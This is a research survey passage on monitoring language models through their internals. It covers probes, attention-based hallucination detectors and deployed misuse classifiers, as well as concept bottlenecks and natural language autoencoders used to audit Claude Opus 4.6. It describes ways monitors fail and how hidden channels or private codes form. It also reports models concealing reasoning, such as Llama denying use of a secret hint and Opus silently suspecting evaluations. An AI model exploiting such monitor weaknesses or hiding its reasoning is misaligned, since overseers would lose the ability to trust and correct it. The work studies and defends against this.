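Cross-attention can also help find facts that a model leaves out. Juraska and Walker (2021) studied systems that turn structured data into sentences in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*. The input might list a video game's name, rating, genres and player perspective, and the output should mention every item. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, works with existing encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART and needs no further training.

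SEA-GUIDE looks for three patterns in the attention weights. In the first decoder layer, a weight above 0.9 on an input token usually means that the model has just copied that token, so SEA-GUIDE marks the item as mentioned. In the lower half of the layers, a moderate average weight (above 0.4 in T5-small) suggests that the model is about to paraphrase an item, for example by writing "distasteful" for "poor". SEA-GUIDE marks this item provisionally, since the model may write about something else instead. When the model is about to end the text, it tends to attend again to items it has left out. If the average weight on a provisionally marked item is above 0.1 at that moment, SEA-GUIDE removes the mark.

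The system generates ten candidate texts and picks the one with the fewest missing items. The table shows the share of items that T5-small omitted, repeated or got wrong. For comparison, Juraska and Walker also selected candidates with hand-written matching rules that took them dozens of hours to develop.

| Dataset | No check | SEA-GUIDE | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games (ViGGO) | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
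| Restaurants (E2E) | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Several domains (MultiWOZ) | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

The external rules did better again, but they had an advantage because they were also used to count the errors. SEA-GUIDE did almost as well without using any knowledge of the subject, with settings that Juraska and Walker had tuned only on the video game data.

This success is surprising because Moradi and colleagues advised against using attention to diagnose missing content. They tested whether changing the attention weights would change the output, whereas SEA-GUIDE only requires the weights to correlate with what the model mentions. SEA-GUIDE also works on short lists of clearly separated items, where omissions are much easier to find than in the summary of a long document.

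SEA-GUIDE has trouble with yes/no items because the models attend mostly to the item's name and little to its value. One input listed the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon* as available for Linux but not on Steam or Mac. The model wrote that it was available on none of the three, and SEA-GUIDE detected no error. This output also used the source but got it wrong. Juraska and Walker exclude invented content from the method's scope because they see no reason for cross-attention to behave predictably when a model writes something unrelated to its input.

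### Speech recognition

Speech recognizers also hallucinate. Whisper, a widely used encoder-decoder model from OpenAI, sometimes writes coherent sentences when the recording contains only noise. A transcript should follow the audio in order, so cross-attention normally moves steadily forwards through the recording. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper on phones, treats a new token as a hallucination and stops writing if attention in the last decoder layer shifts backwards. Translation has no such simple rule because word order differs between languages.

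The encoder's output can reveal the problem even earlier, so a check at the interface could run before the decoder writes anything. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a linear classifier can detect signs of hallucination in the encoder's activations, and that the signs are clearer in deeper layers. By adjusting these activations, they reduced hallucinations on recordings without speech from 72.6% to 14.1% in a small version of Whisper and from 86.9% to 27.3% in a large one, with a slight loss of accuracy on real speech. However, a separate program that detects speech in the audio might serve the same purpose as such a check, because the encoder has no information that the recording lacks.

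Probes on the decoder also work. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe on the residual stream at the decoder's 22nd layer, applied once the text is complete, predicts hallucinations with 88.1% accuracy on Common Voice, a collection of recordings. It also found that the decoder's vectors clearly separate speech from other sounds, even though Whisper writes confident transcripts for both.

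*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) compared several monitoring points inside Whisper's decoder. The final output of a decoder layer was slightly better evidence than the output of its cross-attention step, so the interface itself had no special advantage. The best detector read the whole sequence of decoder states. It caught 63% of hallucinations, and 68% of its flags were correct. It had no access to a correct transcript, but its F1 score was 65.5%, compared with 62.8% for the best detector based on text features. Internal access was therefore better than an external check here, unlike in the translation results.

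Newer speech systems built on decoder-only models have no cross-attention to inspect. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) studies two of these, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. It trains simple classifiers on the attention heads' attention to the audio positions, much as the Lookback Lens detector does for text. The audio still occupies known positions in the sequence, so a monitor can measure attention to the source without a separate encoder-decoder interface.

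## Monitoring decoder-only models

An observer can still check how a decoder-only model has processed a prompt before the model answers. The causal mask stops prompt tokens from drawing on the answer, so the vectors at their positions are final before the model writes its first word. But no single set of vectors carries everything from the prompt to the answer. Later tokens can draw on the prompt's keys and values at every layer, so an observer who watches one layer may miss information that reached the answer through another. The mask also stops each prompt token from drawing on the tokens after it, so a probe for the meaning of "bank" in "The bank closed early" has to use a later token.

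### Where a monitor can attach

The most common monitoring point is the residual stream at one layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes probes that combine the vectors from several layers.

A monitor can also use the attention weights from the answer tokens to the prompt tokens, or the key-value cache. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) add small trainable adapters to the model and keep them switched off until the conversation ends. They then switch the adapters on and ask the model a yes-or-no question about its own behaviour, such as whether a user's hint changed its answer. The model answers using the stored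 keys and values from every layer.

The design of a decoder-only model does not indicate which layer is best to monitor. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes at different layers to predict a model's errors. The best layer was 18% of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 61% through Qwen 2.5 7B and 79% through Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A monitoring team therefore has to test several layers on labelled examples for each new model.

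### The Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, rebuilt something like the source's share in an encoder-decoder model. They wanted to detect statements that a document in the prompt does not support. For each attention head, they compare the average weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a token the model has already written:

lookback ratio = A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer)

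Suppose the prompt is "The bank closed early" and the model has written "La banque". One attention head puts 0.6 of its weight on the four English words and 0.4 on the two French ones. The average weight is 0.15 per English word and 0.2 per French word, so the head's ratio is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.43. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios per token. The Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of text and passes the averages to a linear classifier.

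To get training data, the group had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and use documents to answer 2,655 questions. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages, and its labels agreed with human judgments 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries.

The table compares the Lookback Lens with a classifier that uses the residual stream at layer 28. In the "passages" test, the classifiers classified passages that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported. In the "windows" test, they classified every run of eight tokens, which is closer to what a monitor would have to do. The figures are AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance.

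| Trained on → tested on | Passages, Lookback Lens | Passages, layer 28 | Windows, Lookback Lens | Windows, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 91.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 97.3 |
| Questions → summaries | 85.3 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Summaries → summaries | 88.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| Summaries → questions | 82.0 | 84.7 | 66.0 | 58.8 |

On windows, the residual stream worked much better than attention ratios for a familiar task and worse for a new one, where neither method did well. Attention ratios probably contain less detail about the particular task, which would explain both differences.

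The group also used the Lookback Lens to improve the model's text. The model generated eight candidates for the next eight tokens, and the Lookback Lens selected the one it rated best supported. On a news dataset that the Lookback Lens had not trained on, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. An external checker that compares only the texts reached 59.0%, but it had trained on 731,000 labelled examples, compared with 1,000 for the Lookback Lens.

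Encoder-decoder models have cross-attention heads designed to attend to the source, but in Llama, a decoder-only model, the useful signal was spread over many heads. A classifier transferred from questions to summaries scored 71.2 with the ten most important heads, 82.8 with the top hundred, and 85.3 with all of them. For some heads, more attention to the model's own words indicated a *correct* statement. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the answer self-consistent.

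### Moving a monitor to another model

Chuang and colleagues also applied the classifier they trained on the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion version, which has 1,600 heads. To do this, they ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's. On question-answering passages, the transferred classifier scored 80.6, compared with 93.3 for one trained on the larger model.

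Transfer fails without such a map because heads are numbered arbitrarily. A layer sums its heads' contributions, so swapping two heads along with their parameters leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Head 13 in one model therefore has no particular connection with head 13 in another. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04.

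The group then trained detectors on five of six models and tested them on the sixth, repeating this with each model held out in turn. The Lookback Lens averaged an AUROC of 51.5, close to chance. Matching attention heads across models beforehand raised this to 57.1, but using the probabilities the models gave their own words scored higher, at 59.8. The group's own detector, LEMON, scored 69.4. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, and it adds about 6% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model needs to generate text. LEMON can therefore be used on a new model from the first day, though at 69.4 it would still raise many false alarms.

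### Probes on deployed models

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read the prompt, because Gemini already computes the activations that the probe uses. The simplest kind of probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. One harmful request hardly changes the average in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, and this probe missed 99% of the attacks in prompts that long.

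Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, which have more tokens that could trigger one. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the group computed a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest one.

| | Average probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
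|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Although it was trained only on short prompts, the window probe did about as well as the language model overall, but it was much worse at recognizing disguised attacks. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

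Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system for blocking help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system without probes. Some of the flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. That figure is for the whole system, and the first-stage probe can flag far more exchanges because its flags lead only to a second check.

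### False alarms in long tasks

A rate that is acceptable for single requests may be too high for an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. If each step of a safe task has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty.

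Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a good AUROC can be misleading in this setting. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent retrieves. A probe used the agent's activations just after the agent had processed such an instruction to predict whether the agent would comply. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to cause false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent complied in at least one of ten attempts. A threshold meant to cause false alarms on 10% of tasks caused them on 18.7%.

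Low false-alarm rates are hard to guarantee because the threshold depends on the few safe tasks with the highest scores. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* safe tasks. If all *m* scores happen to fall in the lowest 95% of safe-task scores, more than 5% of future safe tasks will exceed the threshold. The probability of this is 0.95^m, which drops below 5% only when *m* reaches 59. In another of Gao's tests, the operator would have had only 23 independent safe examples, too few to be confident of even a 10% false-alarm rate.

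Activation monitors did better on two other benchmarks, where they also had access to features of the visible text. With thresholds meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of upcoming refusals. Their AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935, within a few points of the AUROC of the monitor that caught nothing.

### Whether the original activations matter

An ideal monitor could work out a model's activations from the prompt, but a real monitor may gain from being given them. Oldfield and colleagues tested how much it gains on four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The user asked each model whether the writer of a story from an online forum was in the wrong, and hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have answered differently without the hint.

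The group trained some monitors on the key-value cache from the original conversation. Others used caches that the same model produced from an altered version: a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an extra instruction at the start. Monitors trained on the original cache had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Changing the format or adding an instruction lowered this by about 0.01, while paraphrasing lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.91. In all the group's tests, including one with an agent, the original cache beat the best alternative by at most 0.014.

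An auditor who has the model and an exact transcript could therefore run the text through the model again and lose very little. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's answer, which suggests they matter most when a decision is sensitive to small details.

A much simpler measure, the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, also did well. It had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 without access to earlier layers. Much of what activation monitors detect may therefore be the model's confidence in its answer.

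### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Carmichael measured how much of a probe's success comes from the model's confidence, which is the probability of its top choice for the next token. The study uses Wikipedia text and measures how badly the model predicts each token by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. For example, after "The bank closed", a model might give "today" 90% and "early" 1%. If the next word is "early", the model's confidence and loss are both high.

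A linear probe on the residual stream learns which tokens have a higher loss than the model's confidence would suggest. Carmichael then calculates a partial correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, which removes the part that confidence explains. With one control, the formula is

ρ = (r_pl − r_pc r_lc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_lc²))

Here *p* is the probe's score, *l* the loss and *c* the confidence, and each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them. All the correlations use ranks instead of raw values. If the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. Carmichael also controls for the length of the residual vector.

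In the smallest version of GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with these controls. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, and between 43.8% and 75.8% in individual models. A probe that seems to detect errors may therefore mostly be measuring confidence, which a monitor can get from the output.

Some of the remaining signal may also be available in the final layer. Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from that layer and controlled for its predictions as well. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained, so the probe on a middle layer had picked up signal that the small network could not recover from the final layer.

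The probe added little in practice to a confidence monitor. When each flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens, 10.8% of all errors were caught only by the probe. Random flagging in place of the probe would have caught 8.1% that the monitor missed. At a flag rate of 20%, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. The probes also did little better than chance at detecting fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

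### What the Pythia models show about architecture

Carmichael's most striking results come from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, except for one version trained on a copy with duplicates removed. The results in the last column also control for the final-layer predictions.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Vector width | Partial correlation | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
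| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **410M** | **24** | **16** | **1,024** | **0.105** | **0.043** |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **1.4B** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.106** | **0.003** |
| **1.4B, no duplicates** | **24** | **16** | **2,048** | **0.100** | **−0.012** |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
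| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, while the others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size does not explain the gap, since the 1B model scored 0.246 and lies between the 410M and 1.4B models, which are both in the low-scoring group. Choosing another layer did not help, and a more powerful nonlinear probe reached at most 0.172.

The weak models scored higher early in training, when the 1B model scored 0.315 and the 1.4B model 0.297. Both later fell below 0.15, and only the 1B model recovered. The 1.4B model still ended up better at predicting text, so ordinary performance measures would not have revealed the loss of the signal.

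These results show that decoder-only models with similar training can differ greatly in how easily a probe can read their errors, but they do not establish which design choice is responsible. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the results cannot separate the effects of depth and head count. The learning rate and batch size also changed with model size, and the three weak results come from only two sizes.

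Judging by other model families, this combination is unlikely to be harmful in itself. The second-smallest GPT-2 model has the same number of layers, number of heads and vector width as Pythia 410M, yet all four GPT-2 models scored between 0.29 and 0.30. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe affects which designs lose the signal. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, since architecture and training seem to determine the result together.

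The study is also about errors in predicting text, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. A model that predicts text poorly might still have activations in which a probe can easily detect deception or a harmful request.

### Comparing the two architectures

None of the monitoring studies described so far compares an encoder-decoder with a decoder-only model of similar size trained on the same data. The cross-attention detector for translation had an AUROC of 87.2%, and the Lookback Lens scored about 66% on windows from a new task, but these figures are not comparable because the studies used different tasks, models and definitions of hallucination.

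*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* tests cross-attention in a decoder-only model. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compressed a user's history of news articles into eight vectors and gave them to a frozen model that sorted further articles into categories. One version placed the vectors before the text, and another also added cross-attention to them. Adding cross-attention improved accuracy in their setup, but they did not test whether it made the model easier to monitor.

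Their experiments show why a test that swaps a model's source to measure its dependence on that source should control for topic. Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. When the replacement had similar articles in the same categories, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the original effect came from the change of topic.

A fair comparison could start with matched pairs like those that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained to compare performance and efficiency. Researchers would give both models in a pair the same task and labelled examples, search for the best monitoring point in each, and include a monitor given only the prompt. They would also need several pairs with different depths and training recipes. Carmichael's scores for decoder-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.093 to 0.313, so a difference within a single pair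 might be unrelated to the division between encoder and decoder.

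## Layers and readers designed to be legible

The monitors described so far search for information in whatever form training left it. Developers can also design a readable interface. They can build a layer with named contents into the model, or leave the model unchanged and train a second one to translate its vectors into concepts or sentences.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits an image classifier into two networks. The first, *g*, takes the image and scores each concept on a fixed list. The second, *f*, receives only those scores and predicts the answer. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the answer was one of 200 species. For knee X-rays, the concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and the answer was a grade for the severity of arthritis.

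Each training image *x* comes with the correct answer *y* and a label c_j for every concept. In joint training, the two networks together minimize

L = L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, the second penalizes wrong concept scores, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ were zero, this would be an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and nothing would train the scores to match the concepts they are named after. Developers can also train the first network on the concept labels alone, then train the second on the first network's scores.

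The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depended on the task. Jointly trained bottleneck models misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and training the two parts one after the other raised the error to 24.3%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did no worse than the standard one, probably because the listed signs cover nearly everything that determines the grade.

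Because the answer depends only on the scores, a person can correct the model by hand. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can enter the right value, and the second network then computes a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true labels, correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A probe on an ordinary network doesn't allow this kind of correction, because changing the probe's reading doesn't affect the model.

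### How a score of 0.73 can mean more than "yes"

A concept label is yes or no, but a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which leaves room for leakage. Suppose a model sorts emails into scams and genuine messages using a single concept, "mentions a bank". Half of the emails mention a bank. Half contain a link to a fake website, whether or not they mention a bank, and those are the scams. The yes-or-no label reveals nothing about the link, so a second network that received only the label could do no better than guess. Joint training might produce these scores instead:

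| Email | Score for "mentions a bank" | Scam? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, fake link | 0.73 | Yes |
| Bank, no link | 0.93 | No |
| No bank, fake link | 0.27 | Yes |
| No bank, no link | 0.07 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the concept's accuracy would show no errors. But the score carries two bits, one more than the label, and the second network can learn that 0.73 and 0.27 mean "scam" and so always be right. An auditor who saw a score of 0.73 next to the verdict "scam" would probably conclude that the model distrusts emails about banks.

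Joint training favours this leak whenever λ is below about 3.6, because the scores add an average of (−log₂ 0.73 − log₂ 0.93) / 2, or about 0.28 bits, to the concept loss but reduce the answer loss by one bit. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because the network can switch to scores of 0.99 and 0.999 for "yes" and 0.01 and 0.001 for "no". These add only 0.008 bits, so the leak still lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 125. The leak also interferes with correction by hand, since an operator who changes 0.73 to 1 unknowingly deletes the information about the link.

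*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that real concept models leak in this way and that the natural remedies do not fully work. Leakage can occur even without joint training. A network that has only learned to recognize handwritten fours will probably score a nine higher than a zero, because a nine looks more like a four, and a second network can use that difference to tell them apart. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency methods to trace concept scores back to the image and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

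Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the email example, much as a ranked list without probabilities did in Dalmia and colleagues' speech recognizers. Rounding works less well when the list of concepts is long, because a model can encode other information in concepts that hardly matter for the answer.

An interface that looks ordinary to people can still carry hidden information. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of image networks that turn an aerial photograph into a street map and the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded realistic maps and accurate reconstructions. Details that a street map doesn't show, such as skylights, reappeared in the reconstructed photographs because the first network had hidden them in the map as a faint pattern of colour variations that people could not see. The reward for accurate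 reconstruction was enough to produce this hidden channel without anyone asking for it.

### Concept layers and codebooks in language models

Concept bottlenecks are harder to apply to language, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. A token can carry 18 bits, so a layer of yes-or-no concepts would need at least 18 of them just to tell the tokens apart, and 18 concepts chosen for that purpose would be an arbitrary numbering of the tokens.

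Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore built two designs in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). For classifying texts, they had a language model propose the concepts and scored the training texts automatically, which avoids the hand labelling that the original method required. A linear layer then classifies each text from its scores, with accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier. For generating text, they added unlabelled units alongside the concept units, and the model uses both to predict the next token.

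In the second design, the concept layer is only a partial bottleneck because information also passes through unlabelled units. To keep the named concepts out of those units, the group trained a classifier to find them there and trained the units to make the classifier fail. An operator can then steer the text by changing a concept's score. But anything not on the list of named concepts still passes through the unlabelled units. If the list covered only sentiment and topic, for example, the concept scores would not reveal a plan to leave an important fact out of a summary.

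In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) limited the form of the information a layer passes on, without specifying in advance what it would represent. They replaced a network's internal vectors with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, the codebook. Each code is either on or off, so it has no score that could carry hidden information. A layer that may choose 8 codes out of 10,000, for instance, can pass on at most 91 bits per token. They trained language models of up to 410 million parameters this way, with only a modest loss in performance. Some codes represented concepts such as months of the year or negative emotions, and switching on a code during generation moved the text towards its topic. Researchers still have to work out afterwards what each code means, and combinations of codes may carry meanings that no single code has.

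### Predictive concept decoders

All these designs require developers to train the model differently, so they cannot be applied to a model that already exists. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts the bottleneck in a separate reader and leaves the model unchanged. In the reader, an encoder turns the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses the list to answer questions about the model in plain language. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to produce a list that is useful for many questions.

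For the activation vector *a* at one token, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The matrix W_enc scores the vector on each of 32,768 concepts, and *b* is a constant offset for each concept. TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns the remaining 16 into a vector for the decoder.

For each token, the choice of 16 concepts can carry about 196 bits, and their scores, at 16 bits each, can carry another 256. The total is about 452 bits, compared with 65,536 for the full vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model studied. More than half of the 452 bits are in the scores, which the concepts' names do not describe, so the same kind of leak as in the email example could still occur.

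The reader first trains on unlabeled web text. Llama processes a passage, the encoder reads its activations at 16 tokens, and the decoder uses the concepts to predict the next 16 tokens. The decoder then trains on questions about what Llama infers about a user, such as the user's marital status. An automated procedure names each concept from the passages that activate it most. Some names are hard to use. For example, when Llama inferred that a user was male, the relevant concepts included ones named "Jeff" and "Luis".

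Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. One jailbreak asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story about a dream. The decoder recognized the harmful action in 50% of the dream cases, using only the activations on the prompt. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, recognized it in less than 30%. In another test, the user gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often mentioned the secret hint.

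The reader was best at revealing the hint when the group removed the bottleneck and gave the decoder the full vectors. On the most complicated jailbreak, this more than tripled its success. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a more accurate answer and one that can be traced to a list of concepts. More training data narrowed the gap in several tests, but the concepts stopped becoming more interpretable at around 100 million tokens. With enough data, standard sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a vector from a short list of features, produced more interpretable concepts than the bottleneck did.

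Llama usually cited the user's safety when it refused harmful requests, but the decoder named legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so this is weaker evidence for the decoder's explanation than it looks. The evidence is more convincing for an arithmetic error, in which Llama often judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decoder sometimes described Llama as considering dates. Concepts for dates were active in over 90% of these cases, and earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

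### Natural language autoencoders

A list of concepts still needs interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used English text as the bottleneck. Their system, from Anthropic, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives one activation vector *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor *R* receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes the average of

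‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The group reports success as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average vector. Both parts first learn from summaries of the text that produced each vector, which gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's usual style keep the text close to ordinary English.

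Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. Because of this, the auditors searched for and found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

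In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

Researchers can also test whether the model uses what an explanation describes by editing the explanation and converting it back into a vector. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The result is better evidence than a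 readable explanation alone, because it shows that the described information affects the output.

For some important claims there is no such test. Explanations often suggested that Opus suspected it was in a safety evaluation, even when its written reasoning did not mention this. The suspicion appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the group made the test scenarios more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of being tested. However, the verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it could infer from traces of an artificial scenario that the text looks like a test, even if Opus had not drawn that conclusion. This is a long-standing problem with powerful probes, which can work out the answer themselves.

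### Testing the explanations claim by claim

The explanations also contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

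In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that this follows from the training objective, which doesn't require an explanation to rule anything out. The study used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It compared the original explanation of an activation with rival accounts by running each through the reconstructor and selecting the one whose reconstruction came closest to the real activation. A human monitor would have a harder task because they would have no access to the activation.

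The original explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat explanations that differed from it in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which may be no better than chance.

Such a change barely affects the judge's score because it is small and almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, so by Pythagoras the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. The false claim therefore adds about 0.06 degrees to the error, whereas an explanation of a different conversation adds nearly 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the judge penalized harmless rewording more than the false claim.

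The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations, and it depends on treating the verbalizer's own explanation as true. If the verbalizer made up the original claim, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge would do no better than chance. All the claims were about the content of the conversation, so a monitor could check them by reading it. The study did not test claims about plans or intentions, which an overseer would most want to check.

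Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result with a different method. The study replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference, although the explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. It detected a topic known to be in the vectors only 28% of the time. Still, the score seems to depend on the gist of the explanations, since it survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the study masked the content words.

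### Private codes

The second part of an autoencoder learns alongside the first, so the two could develop a private language, as the map-making networks did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. Denamganaï also found that a typical rewrite by an outside model did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of another conversation. However, about one rewrite in twenty did more than 25% as much, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

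In a much smaller artificial setting, Dingeto did find private codes. The texts came from templates with slots for details, such as an object in a story, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer made false claims that the reconstructor relied on. For example, it might consistently name the wrong object, and the reconstructor would decode what that stood for. With a separately trained reconstructor, the false claims lost most of their effect, while the true ones kept theirs.

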